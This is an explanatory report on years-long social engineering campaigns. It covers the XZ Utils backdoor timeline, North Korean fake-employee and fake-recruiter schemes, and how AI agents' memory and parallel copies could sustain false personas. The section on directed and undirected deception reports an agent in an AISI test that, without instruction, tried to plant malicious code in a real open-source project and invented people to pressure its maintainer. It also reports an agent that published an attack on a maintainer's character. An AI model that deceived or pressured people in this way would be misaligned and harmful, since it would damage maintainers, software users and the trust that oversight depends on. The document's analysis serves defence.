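# AI agents and years-long social engineering campaigns

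## What a slow social engineering campaign involves

Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving people instead of breaking technical protections. Examples include a caller who claims to be from an office's IT department and asks for a password, and a swindler who spends a year as a widower's online companion before mentioning an investment. NIST's *social engineering*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, collects several official definitions. The narrow ones cover little more than tricking someone into revealing a password, while the broad ones also cover unauthorized access and fraud, and include "associating with the individual to gain confidence and trust" as a method.

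Much social engineering is over quickly. The familiar form is phishing, which NIST classes as a digital form of social engineering. Attackers send fake emails that look genuine, to extract information directly or to steer people to a fake website. In September 2025, attackers wanted to tamper with chalk and debug, two small packages that many JavaScript programs use. They registered a web address resembling that of npm, the service through which JavaScript developers publish their packages. Three days later they used it to email Josh Junon, who looked after the packages, threatening to lock Junon's account. Their fake login page captured the username, password and one-time security code together. OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers*, an article on a security blog, says that Junon was multitasking during a stressful week. It also says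 that attackers like phishing because they can send one template to dozens of people and it only has to work once.

A slow campaign is a deception in which someone builds trust for months or years before exploiting it. The attacker works through a persona, an invented person with a name, a history and accounts. For most of the campaign, the persona only does useful work or keeps somebody company. In the XZ Utils case, an attacker used two and a half years of mostly genuine contributions to get a backdoor into the compression software. A backdoor is hidden code that gives its author secret access to the systems that run it.

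A phisher steals a password, and the theft tends to leave traces, such as an odd web address or a login from a strange place. At the end of a slow campaign, the target gives the attacker access on purpose, so there may be no forged address or odd login to spot. The attacker is then an insider, someone who has legitimate access to an organisation or project and can misuse it. A maintainer who shares control with a contributor after two years of good work has, as OpenSourceMalware puts it, "done nothing wrong by the norms of the community".

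Such campaigns have been rare, partly because they eat up so much skilled human time.

### The six steps

A slow campaign has six steps. An invented volunteer-run animal charity, whose list of 40,000 donors would be worth money to fraudsters, serves as the example throughout.

1. Choose a target. The attacker looks for something valuable that few people guard. At the charity a single treasurer looks after the donor list, and has asked twice in the newsletter for help.
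2. Invent a person. "Tom Pryce", a retired bookkeeper who lives too far away to visit, joins the charity's online forum. He has a photograph and a few years of posts about rescue dogs.
3. Earn trust. Tom repairs the accounts spreadsheet, answers members' questions and asks after the treasurer's knee operation. This goes on for eleven months, and the work is all good.
4. Apply pressure. Two new members complain that receipts are late and ask why nobody lets Tom help properly. Both are sockpuppets, extra false accounts that make one party look like several independent people.
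5. Gain access. The treasurer, with some relief, gives Tom a login to the donor database.
6. Betray and conceal. Tom copies the list one evening and then carries on answering questions for weeks. When donors start getting fraudulent letters, nobody thinks of Tom.

*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which models fraud that uses generative AI, divides the process into eight stages instead, from reconnaissance to the leverage an attacker keeps afterwards. It includes a feedback loop because attackers may repeat work within a stage or return later to the same target or its network. The six steps can also overlap, repeat or be skipped. Pressure can begin while the persona is still earning trust, and some attackers never need it. If the treasurer refuses the login, Tom can go back to fixing spreadsheets and ask again in the spring.

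Step three is hard for a defender to detect because an honest retired bookkeeper would have left exactly the same record as Tom. If the attacker had lost interest after eleven months, the charity would have gained some free bookkeeping. Step four is easier to detect. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) lists warning signs for software projects, and several of them belong to this step: endorsements from other unknown members, persistent requests for more authority, and a false sense of urgency that pushes people to skip a check. These signs are not proof of an attack, since honest volunteers get impatient too.

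### How an open-source project works

Several of the best-documented slow campaigns targeted open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Attackers chose these projects because of the way they are run.

Anyone can propose a change to the project by copying its code, editing the copy, and submitting the edit as a pull request. Maintainers decide what goes into the project and publish its releases. One of them reads the pull request and may ask for corrections, merge the change into the project, or refuse it. Contributors who do this well for long enough may get commit access, which lets them change the code directly, without another person's approval.

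The right to publish releases is separate from commit access. A maintainer periodically packages the current code as a numbered release, which most users install and rarely compare with the public code. In July 2025 attackers phished an npm access token from the maintainer of the package eslint-config-prettier and used it to publish four malicious versions. OpenSourceMalware reports that they didn't change the project's public code. A persona can therefore aim for either right, and a small project often gives both to the same person.

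Open-source projects usually appoint maintainers without a job interview or an identity check. Ginn and Arasaratnam, who at the time led two foundations that support open-source work, write that projects welcome contributions from anyone, anywhere, but that a maintainer's powers require "a higher level of earned trust". In practice, projects trust an account name with a history of good work. This is a sensible way to run a volunteer project, but it also means that the normal route to promotion looks the same from outside as the third step of a slow campaign.

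The maintainers these campaigns target are often few and tired. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), written by a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, says this Python charting library gets about 130 million downloads a month. Many JavaScript projects depend on a small team or a single developer, and Ginn and Arasaratnam describe these developers as overwhelmed by companies that rely on their work and give very little back. Their alert recommends that a second developer review each change before anyone merges it, "if possible", which it isn't for a project with only one maintainer.

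A small project can be worth a long campaign if its releases reach many computers, which they do by two main routes. The first is through other programs. Programmers build on existing packages, which rely on further packages, and automatic tools download them all from services such as npm. The second is through Linux distributions such as Debian or Fedora, which are complete operating systems assembled from the releases of thousands of separate projects. Much of the internet's server traffic runs on them. The people who package a project for a distribution check that it builds and works, but they can't reread every line of every project, so they rely on the maintainer's reputation. Debian adds new versions to a branch called unstable before they enter its stable release, which leaves some time to find problems. Ordinary updates then install the code on machines whose owners have never heard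 of the project. An attack that reaches many users through software or a supplier they all trust is called a supply-chain attack.

### What an AI agent is, and what "tireless" means

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code, whereas a chatbot answers a message and stops. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* gives much the same definition of an agent. The model receives the goal and chooses an action, such as opening a web page. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and this software "scaffolding". An agent told to fix a bug in an open-source project might read the complaint, search the code, edit a file, run the tests and open a pull request, without anyone typing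 anything in between.

The model itself keeps nothing between working sessions, so it relies on notes to continue earlier work. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of the company's coding agent starts with a fresh context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a folder of files that Claude models can create, read, edit and delete. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the folder before doing anything else and to assume that an interruption could erase anything it has not written down. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log and a checklist. Each later session reads them, does its work and updates the log before it ends. In one experiment, Anthropic had three agents, a planner, a generator and an evaluator, build complete applications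 this way over several hours.

The folder sits on the customer's own storage, and any later session that can open it can continue from where the last one stopped. This would work for a persona as well as for a half-finished program, because the invented biography, the old conversations and the date of the knee operation are all text in a file.

AI agents are tireless partly because they can wait. Nothing runs between sessions, and a timer or an incoming message starts the next one. The length of the gap, whether an hour or eight months, makes no difference to the model. A human running a persona for eight months has to stay interested, stay employed, and remember what the persona said about its children.

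Many copies of an agent can also run at once. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature that lets a lead agent assign work to several others, which research, write and test in parallel. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that several agents can use one store of notes at the same time without overwriting each other's changes. Companies want these features for ordinary office and programming work, but the same features would let one person run Tom Pryce and both complaining members without mixing up their stories.

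An agent can also give targets sustained attention with little human effort. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can use language models for large-scale, highly personalised social engineering, which used to require a large staff. The recipients still have as little time as before. The Shamblog reports that Matplotlib's maintainers have had to cope with a surge of poor contributions from coding agents, and now require any new code to involve a human who can demonstrate an understanding of the change.

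An agent that does not tire can put more effort into a campaign, but this does not make it good at deceiving people. If it writes something wrong in its notes, it may carry the mistake into every later session.

### Directed and undirected deception

The deception described so far is directed, meaning that a person sets out to deceive someone and tells an agent to play a false part. In undirected deception, an agent deceives someone without being told to, because doing so helps it complete its task.

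*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, makes nearly the same distinction. It defines misuse as cases where the user is the adversary, and misalignment as cases where the AI system is. Misalignment requires the system to "knowingly" cause harm that its developer did not intend, but the paper uses the word broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive. This broad usage is useful because it allows an agent's behaviour to be classified without first settling whether the agent has intentions in any deep sense.

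The clearest example of undirected deception comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026 it gave agents a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent "was never instructed to deceive". AISI could not establish how far the agent was treating the task as fictional.

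Some cases fall between categories. After the matplotlib maintainer who writes The Shamblog closed a pull request from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer's character. People who run such agents often give them a starting personality and let them act with little supervision. The operator, who later came forward, had deployed the agent, but by the maintainer's account, the agent wrote and published the attack autonomously. Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures and say that their categories overlap.

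Whether a person directs the deception hardly matters to the target, but it affects how long the deception is likely to last. A person who directs a campaign can plan from the first day for it to run two years. Undirected deception grows out of a task, and there is no obvious reason for it to continue after the task ends. In the AISI test, the agents' unsanctioned actions took place within four days. Undirected deception would become a slow campaign only if people gave agents tasks that run for months.

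Whether someone directed the agent also affects who is likely to stop it. The operator of an undirected agent usually wants to know what it is doing. AISI's own security staff noticed strange traffic leaving their systems and had shut everything down within about an hour. If the operator is directing the agent, they are also hiding it, so the remaining safeguards are the model's refusal to help, monitoring by the company that supplies the model, and the target's caution. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the first two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that people can run them where no supplier is watching.

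## How the XZ Utils backdoor was prepared, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files. Lasse Collin designed its file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008. Files compressed in this format are about 30% smaller than with gzip, the older standard. Package installers and the Linux kernel adopted the format, so XZ Utils ended up on a huge number of Linux machines. By 2021, Collin was maintaining the project alone as an unpaid hobby.

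Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces in detail how an attacker using the name "Jia Tan" took over much of the project. Cox could build the timeline because Collin and Tan did a lot of their work on a public mailing list and in public code. They also talked in private, where outsiders can't check what they said. In *A backdoor in xz*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, helsleym (2024) suggests that the attacker may have moved the conversation off the list for this reason. That is possible, though people who work on the same project also have plenty of innocent reasons to talk privately.

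### The first patches

According to Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, whoever ran the persona opened the account JiaT75 on 26 January 2021 on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code. On 29 October 2021, Tan emailed a first patch, or proposed code change, to the XZ mailing list. It added a settings file for text editors. The second, a month later, fixed a small problem in how the software was built. More followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with them even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

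In November 2021 another project, libarchive, accepted a change from Tan that replaced one text-printing function with a less secure one, and nobody objected. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, call this the first suspicious change, but they are not sure it was related to XZ. It could have been an early test of how carefully reviewers read, or sloppy work.

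### Eight emails to Lasse Collin

In April 2022 someone called "Jigar Kumar" joined the mailing list and complained that one of Tan's patches was making no progress. Patches, Kumar wrote, "spend years on this mailing list". (Cox dates the first complaint to 22 April, but the timestamps Securelist reprints start on 27 April.) In Tan's case the complaint was unfair, because Collin had already accepted four of Tan's patches, but it made Collin look as if he was holding up a willing helper.

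In the mildest message of the campaign, a second newcomer, "Dennis Ens", asked on 19 May whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ, after waiting a week for an answer to an earlier question. In *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, Mensching (2024), a fellow maintainer, considers the question and its wording reasonable, but says it makes a maintainer account for work left undone. In reply, Collin apologised for being slow and, without being asked, publicly named Tan as a possible successor, saying that Tan had been helping in private and might get a bigger role because "my resources are too limited".

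Kumar complained about the patch again on 27 May. On 7 June Kumar told Ens that nothing would happen until the project had a new maintainer, because the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day that he was still interested, but that long-term mental health problems, among other things, had limited his ability to care. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project" and said again that Tan might take a bigger role.

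Both complainants then pressed harder. On 14 June Kumar told Collin "you choke your repo" (the repository, where a project keeps its code) and asked why a change of maintainer should wait for the next big release, as though the change were already settled. On 21 June Ens expressed sympathy about Collin's mental health problems and, in the same sentence, told him to be aware of "your own limits". Collin had given poor health as a reason for going slowly, and Ens used it as a reason for him to step back. Ens also suggested that Collin hand over either the main version or the Java version and keep the other.

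The next day Kumar wrote to Tan instead, asking why Tan couldn't just merge the patch. This let Tan receive more power without having to ask for it on the list.

On 29 June Collin answered that finding a co-maintainer was "not a trivial thing to do", since the person would need skill, time and a lasting interest in this particular software. Tan had spent eight months appearing to have all three. In the same message Collin described Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already" and said that a change was under way. Mensching points out that none of the people demanding faster progress had offered to do any work, so the attacker was the only person offering help.

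The pressure may well have worked, as Cox concludes ("It worked"), but Collin had already brought up a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages arrived. Good patches and an overloaded maintainer might have been enough to get Tan that role, in which case the complaints only sped things up. The attacker had little to lose by trying, since the eight messages from Kumar and Ens that Securelist reprints total only about 350 words.

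### Tan takes over the releases

Tan's authority over the project grew in small steps that each looked like routine maintenance. In September 2022 Tan told the mailing list what the next big release would contain. In October Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, and in November Collin set up a shared address for bug reports. On 30 December Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the first firm evidence of commit access. Collin published one last release in January 2023, and Tan published the next on 18 March.

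Collin later reviewed Tan's changes one by one and published the notes on Tukaani, the project's own website. Most entries are just "OK". Tan made normal mistakes, including a memory leak and a copying error that Collin had to clean up. Tan liked running a spell-checker over the code and Collin didn't. Twice Collin "gave in" when Tan kept pushing for a change that Collin thought unnecessary, and neither change was malicious. To Collin, Tan must have seemed like a keen and slightly stubborn colleague.

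People who had never dealt with Tan also came to trust Tan. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service feeds strange input to important open-source programs to see what breaks. In March 2023 Tan asked for the service's XZ reports to go to Tan's address, and Collin approved the request.

Three months later "Hans Jansen" appeared and offered XZ a speed improvement. The change used a feature that lets a program choose, at startup, the version of a function that best suits the computer's processor. Collin reworked part of the code and Tan merged it. The backdoor later used the same feature to get in, because code that runs at that point can replace one function with another. In July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch the feature off in its tests, saying that it clashed with one of the testing tools. Lins and colleagues explain that an automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because Tan was a listed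 contact for XZ and had a record of contributions. Google's staff approved it quickly. Cox allows that each change could have been innocent on its own.

In January 2024 Tan moved the XZ web page to GitHub, where Tan could control it. According to Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's statement on the incident, Tan never had access to the main website or to Collin's own code server. But Tan didn't need access to either to publish a release that Linux distributions would use.

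### What the backdoor did and where it was hidden

The attacker's target was sshd, the program that controls who can log in to a Linux server remotely. The standard version of sshd doesn't use XZ, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the software that starts and supervises other programs. The systemd component they added for this loaded XZ's compression library, liblzma, so code hidden in liblzma ran inside sshd.

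Once there, the backdoor watched incoming connections for a hidden command, which it ran with full control of the machine before the visitor had logged in. Only someone with a particular secret key could send such a command, so other criminals could not have used the backdoor. Nobody has seen what the attacker meant to run. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that it could in theory have done almost anything, including steal encryption keys or install more malicious software. Distributions that leave sshd unmodified, such as Arch Linux and Gentoo, would have escaped this attack.

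The attacker split the backdoor into two parts and put each where people rarely look. Most of it went into two test files on 23 February 2024. A compression project needs damaged and unusual files to test that its software can handle them. Long before Tan arrived, XZ's instructions had warned that many of these files were made by hand and had no readable source, so a reviewer opening one would expect to see gibberish.

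The test files did nothing without a trigger, which Tan put in a build script, one of the files that tell a computer how to turn the code into a working program. Tan included the script only in the package for release 5.6.0, published on 24 February, so someone who read all the public code would have missed it. An extra script in the package wasn't suspicious in itself, because packaging a release normally adds several, and this one was an altered copy of a standard script. It activated the backdoor only when someone was building a package for a distribution like Debian or Fedora. Freund (2024) suggests in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that this was probably meant to make investigation harder.

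### The rush to get it into Linux distributions

After more than two years of slow preparation, Tan moved quickly in the last five weeks. Debian added 5.6.0 to its unstable branch on 26 February, and the next day Tan began emailing Richard Jones, who works on Fedora, to get it into Fedora too. Around the same time, Tan sabotaged a check for Landlock, a Linux security feature that restricts what a program may do. According to Collin's notes, a single stray full stop was enough to break the check. Cox thinks this was preparation for a different attack, since it did not affect sshd.

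Then two problems turned up. On 29 February a developer unconnected with the attack proposed that systemd stop loading liblzma automatically, as part of a general effort to reduce its dependencies. This would have cut the route from XZ to sshd. The systemd project merged the change on 5 March, so the attacker now had to get the backdoor into distributions before they picked up the new systemd. Cox reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested the attacker had seen this coming and brought the schedule forward. This is only barely possible, because the proposal came five days after the backdoored release, and the attacker would have had to act on two brief mentions of the idea in late January.

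The attacker caused the other problem. On 4 March testers at Red Hat, the company that sponsors Fedora, started seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that looks for mistakes in the way programs use memory. The errors came from the backdoor. Tan published a plausible fix that didn't address the cause, then quietly replaced the two test files with corrected ones. Tan said the new files would be easier to reproduce. Release 5.6.1 followed on 9 March.

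This bug gave the attacker an honest-sounding reason to demand an urgent update. On 25 March Hans Jansen, silent for nine months, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Within about a day two more unknown accounts wrote in support, one saying the errors were interfering with work and the other thanking Jansen for the fix. Thorsten Glaser, a Debian contributor, disliked an outsider uploading such a large change and asked the package's usual maintainer, "Are you well?" One of the new accounts replied by asking everyone to skip the "policy debate" and fix the problem. Debian updated on 27 March. The next day Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

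By then Tan was also close to gaining a role in the Linux kernel, an even more important project. On 20 March Collin had sent the kernel developers a change that listed Tan as a joint maintainer of the kernel's XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant any harm by it.

### How much of the campaign was work

The campaign fits the six steps fairly well, although the steps overlap a lot.

| Step | When | What outsiders can see |
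|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Unknown | Nothing |
| Invent a person | From January 2021 | A GitHub account, an email address and very little life story |
| Earn trust | October 2021 to March 2024 | More than 500 patches across several projects |
| Apply pressure | April to June 2022; March 2024 | Eight emails to the XZ list, later a few to Debian |
| Gain access | June 2022 to January 2024 | Commit access, control of releases, test reports and the web page |
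| Betray and conceal | June 2023 to March 2024 | Jansen's patches, eight malicious changes, two bad releases |

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) instead divides the case into three stages: a few months of legitimate contributions, two years of escalating control, and the deployment in February and March 2024. This division shows how long the takeover lasted, but it could suggest that the useful work stopped early, although Tan was still making real improvements to XZ in February 2024. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) counts only eight malicious changes in total and dates the first to 22 January 2024.

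The first sign that Tan had commit access came fourteen months after Tan's first patch, and the hidden files were added another fourteen months later, in February 2024. The attacker spent some of the second period on preparation and may have spent some of it writing the backdoor. A defender who expected a newly promoted maintainer to misbehave quickly would have relaxed long before the files appeared.

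The visible effort was smaller than the length of the campaign suggests. Five hundred patches over 29 months is about four a week. Nobody outside the campaign knows how long each one took, but many only tidied documentation, while a few reworked the core of the software. If the average was between one and three hours, the patches took 500 to 1,500 hours, or roughly an eighth to a third of one full-time job over the same period. The emails and release announcements add very little. This estimate excludes the private help to Collin. It also excludes the design and testing of the backdoor, which may have taken a specialist months.

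As far as XZ was concerned, then, Tan spent most of the 29 months waiting for Collin to answer, for the next release, and for people to get used to the new arrangement. The sockpuppet accounts sat idle for even longer and needed no upkeep. The attacker did need a competent programmer who could work part-time for more than two years and maintain a working relationship.

### Who Tan was, and whether the complainants were real

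Nobody has publicly identified the person or people behind Tan. *Half a Second* (Mastronardi, last updated July 2026), a book about the case, argues that they may never be identified. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* quotes a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who saw no indication of whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible.

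It is just as unclear how many people were involved. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) leans towards more than one developer. Tan made the malicious changes outside Tan's usual working hours, which is some evidence for a team. Securelist offers three explanations: a second person was using the account, one person was in a hurry, or a team had assigned the job to a member who worked different hours. The amount of visible work doesn't settle the question, since one capable person could have done all of it part-time.

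Amateur investigators have also tried to locate Tan from the time zones recorded with each change. They should be cautious because, according to Collin's notes, he and Tan sometimes recorded changes under each other's names by agreement, and ordinary commands can alter the recorded times. One supposedly suspicious change carried Collin's name because he had written much of it.

Securelist also raises the possibility that Tan was a real contributor who earned the position honestly and was manipulated by others in early 2024. The main reason to doubt this is Hans Jansen. In June 2023, Jansen supplied the feature that the backdoor needed. He returned in March 2024 to promote the backdoored version, and he has no other presence on the internet. So someone was apparently preparing the attack at least eight months before it started. Tan could still have been a genuine volunteer whom somebody recruited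 or coerced between 2021 and 2023.

The case against the complainants is strong but circumstantial. Cox, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, notes that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else online, even in data breaches. Securelist finds the same kinds of spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages from Tan, Kumar and Ens. The Intercept found that the encryption keys for some of the accounts were created on the same day as the first post or a few days earlier, though a user can create a new key for an old address.

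Kumar looks more clearly fake than Ens. Kumar wrote about almost nothing except Tan's patch and the need for a new maintainer. Ens began with a sensible question about the Java version and returned to it in March 2024, with timings of each version compressing a large file. The Java version never contained malicious code, though The Intercept treats this return as more pressure. Ens was either a carefully built sockpuppet or a real and rather tactless user whose complaint happened to suit the attacker. The two accounts that backed Jansen at Debian seem less likely to have been real users, since they appeared at a convenient moment and argued for the backdoored release.

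If these accounts were all sockpuppets, they took little work to create. The Intercept contrasts them with a leaked document from the defence contractor HBGary Federal, which describes giving each invented person an elaborate online history. Kumar and the others had no such history, but it didn't matter, because a maintainer with a pile of unanswered emails has no reason to research the people who sent them.

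### Half a second

By late March 2024, Tan had passed every social check in the way. Collin had worked with Tan for more than two years, Google's testing service treated Tan as XZ's representative, and Debian had accepted the new release despite one contributor's objections.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, came across the backdoor while trying to improve a computer's performance. Freund noticed that logins through sshd were using a surprising amount of processing power on Debian's unstable version, and remembered some odd Valgrind errors from the previous weeks. A login attempt that should have failed in 0.3 seconds took 0.8, because the backdoor searched the program's memory for the functions it needed each time sshd started to handle a connection.

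The attacker had designed the backdoor to be hard to investigate. The slowdown disappeared when Freund started sshd by hand in the usual way, and the backdoor stayed inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. Freund first concluded that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same malicious script in the official XZ releases. Because the XZ project itself seemed to be involved, Freund alerted Debian and a private list for distributions' security teams, rather than the project, on 28 March.

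Freund published the findings the next day and warned, "I am *not* a security researcher". The backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development version and the Fedora 40 beta, but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run. Debian went back to an older version of XZ on 28 March, one day after adopting 5.6.1.

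## False employees and false business partners

Jia Tan never had to show anyone a face, a passport or a bank account, because XZ Utils was a volunteer project and Tan wasn't asking for money. An employer usually wants all three from a new hire. Even so, North Korea has for years placed programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. They join video calls, finish their tasks and send their wages to the government, and some also steal from the company or blackmail it. North Korean hackers also pose as recruiters, founders or investors to reach people who already have valuable access. Many of these deceptions are far shorter than the XZ campaign.

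### How a false employee gets hired and paid

Fortune (2026) reports that the scheme uses thousands of men with training in software development, stationed in China, Russia and elsewhere. Each needs an identity from a country where companies are willing to hire. Some forge documents, while others use pictures of a real person's papers, either supplied by an accomplice or stolen. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian identity broker, took part in a scheme that stole the identities of hundreds of people, according to an FBI official quoted by the US Justice Department. Much of the workers' pay appeared in US tax records under the victims' names.

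NBC News followed an investigation by the security company Nisos, which began with a suspicious applicant called "Jo". Jared Hudson, the company's chief technology officer, recognised the fraud within minutes of meeting Jo and then tried to end the interview without making Jo suspicious. Nisos found a network of at least 20 operatives who had applied for at least 160,000 jobs, or about 8,000 each. At that volume, the scheme can work even if almost every application fails. The XZ attacker, by contrast, had to win over a single maintainer, Collin, and would have lost months of work if he had become suspicious. Contract work is a common route into companies, according to the FBI (2025), and it can put a staffing firm between the worker and the people most likely to ask questions.

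The applicant may use altered video to disguise themselves in the interview, or send someone else. *North Korea's job interview scam runs both ways* (Zorz, 2026) describes stand-ins paid to appear on camera while the North Korean worker feeds them answers and controls their computer. KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea's Fraudulent IT Schemes* quotes a warning that the person who does the job is sometimes not the one who passed the interview.

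Companies often send new hires a laptop, so the scheme also needs a local address. A helper there receives the laptop and connects it so that the worker can control it from abroad while appearing to log in from home. A place with many such machines is called a laptop farm. In June 2025, US authorities announced that they had searched 29 suspected farms in 16 states and seized about 200 computers, according to Homeland Security Today's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies*.

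Once hired, these workers are "oftentimes actually doing the legitimate work they were hired to do", according to the security company Huntress, quoted in The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026). Several people may share one job. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with allied governments, tells companies that the person they deal with may change with the time of day.

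The workers often avoid direct deposit and ask to be paid in cryptocurrency or through a money transfer service. In many cases they give the employer someone else's bank account, and its owner forwards the money abroad for a fee. The North Korean government confiscates most of the salary.

Many of the workers seem to want only the wages, but some also steal from their employers. In one case the Justice Department charged four North Koreans with posing as remote IT workers and then using their employers' trust to steal nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. Others copy the company's code to their own accounts. According to an FBI notice in WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), workers have demanded a ransom for such code after the company discovered them, and have sometimes published it. Because workers can wait to extort the company until the job is ending anyway, they don't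 have to give up wages to do it.

### How large the scheme is

Estimates of the scheme's income differ widely. The US Treasury puts it at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Fortune reports an FBI estimate of hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years. Both could be right only if the scheme grew extremely fast or the two agencies count different things.

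Court cases give firmer and much smaller numbers. CyberScoop reports that five people who pleaded guilty in November 2025 had helped place workers at more than 136 US companies, and the placements brought in over $2.2 million. In a related case, one group of helpers got workers into 64 companies and earned nearly $950,000 in salaries. Both cases average roughly $15,000 to $16,000 per company, which a full-time American programmer earns in about two months. Either the typical job was short or part-time, or investigators traced only some of the money. If the jobs were that short, only a minority of false employees stayed quietly in a company for years.

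The scheme is growing. The security company CrowdStrike told Fortune that the volume of this activity doubled in 2025. It has also moved beyond programming. The Hacker News describes three cases that Huntress investigated in 2026:

- In February, an Australian healthcare company flagged three employees as North Koreans posing as Chinese. Two of their passports looked alike, and the bills they had sent as proof of address contained odd wording.
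- In August, a financial services firm had an employee whose computer was attached to a PiKVM, a small device for controlling a machine from far away. A few days later someone added a video capture card, which can feed outside footage into Zoom as though it came from a webcam.
- Also in August, a sales and marketing employee came under investigation 13 days after starting. The applicant had apparently put a new face on a real person's identity, using details that police had posted online after arresting that person.

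Three cases from one security company, Huntress, are weak evidence of a trend, and Huntress only suspects that the people involved are North Korean. But Recorded Future, another security company, saw one cluster of operatives apply to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025. Healthcare and biotechnology were among its main targets, though healthcare companies may employ programmers too. The sales job is more surprising because it depends more on fluent conversation than on code.

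### What AI does and what people still do

Language models have most visibly helped false applicants with their writing. The FBI and its partners still list clumsy machine translation as a warning sign, but they add that North Koreans may now use language models to write convincing profiles and messages in a second language. This weakens one of the easiest checks employers had. The FBI and its partners also say that the workers use AI to hide their identities and expand their operations, but they give no figures.

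The next most visible use is altering faces. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports advice to watch for face-swapping software in video interviews, and Fortune describes workers who use AI both to hide their faces and to "fabricate work". It is harder to tell how much of the daily work a model does. Programming is among the things AI agents do best, and many honest employees use them with their employer's permission, so a false employee who did the same would not stand out. If agents did most of the work, one person could hold several jobs. That would be hard to distinguish from several people sharing one job, as the alert describes, because both produce unusually long hours.

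The scheme still depends on people for physical tasks and banking. Somebody has to supply real identity papers, plug in the laptop and own the bank account. A better language model doesn't remove this need, and every few extra jobs require another address. These helpers also live where police can reach them. According to HR Dive, two US nationals, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026 for helping workers get jobs at more than 100 employers.

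Software could in principle take over interviews, but the July 2026 alert says the workers are "increasingly likely" to use human stand-ins to open accounts, attend interviews and even meet people face to face. One plausible explanation is that employers have become warier of video and now ask for things that only a real person can do reliably. AI has improved the workers' writing and may have sped up their work, but as far as the public evidence shows, it hasn't reduced the number of accomplices they need.

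### False recruiters

Security researchers use the name Contagious Interview for a North Korean group that poses as an employer. Its members contact developers through social media or freelance sites, usually claiming to represent an AI or cryptocurrency company, and invite them to an interview. The applicant then has to download something, such as a coding exercise, that contains malicious software.

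In September 2026, agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany published a joint advisory on the group, which they call WaterPlum. Zorz reports that between December 2025 and July 2026 it infected more than 30,000 devices in over 100 countries and took money or login details from more than 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) puts the thefts at more than $10.5 million, or about $1,500 per wallet if that total covers the same months. Many relatively small thefts make the operation much closer to phishing than to the XZ campaign, although access to a victim's employer may be worth more than the wallet.

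The agencies also found that Contagious Interview and the remote-worker scheme share staff and infrastructure. Stolen identity documents pass from one to the other, so if a developer sends a passport scan to a fake recruiter, someone in the remote-worker scheme may use it to apply for jobs in the developer's name without the developer's knowledge.

Open-source maintainers get these invitations too. In September 2026 the Rust Project, which develops a popular programming language, warned that attackers were inviting its members and the maintainers of widely used Rust packages to calls about jobs or collaborations. The attackers used newly invented companies with plausible LinkedIn pages. A similar approach had led to the brief compromise of a package called arrayref the month before. Zorz cautions that it is hard to tell whether the same people were behind both.

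### The Axios package

Axios is a JavaScript package for sending and receiving data over the web. In spring 2026, attackers got malicious code into one of its releases by deceiving Jason Saayman, a maintainer. *The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) includes Saayman's description of what happened.

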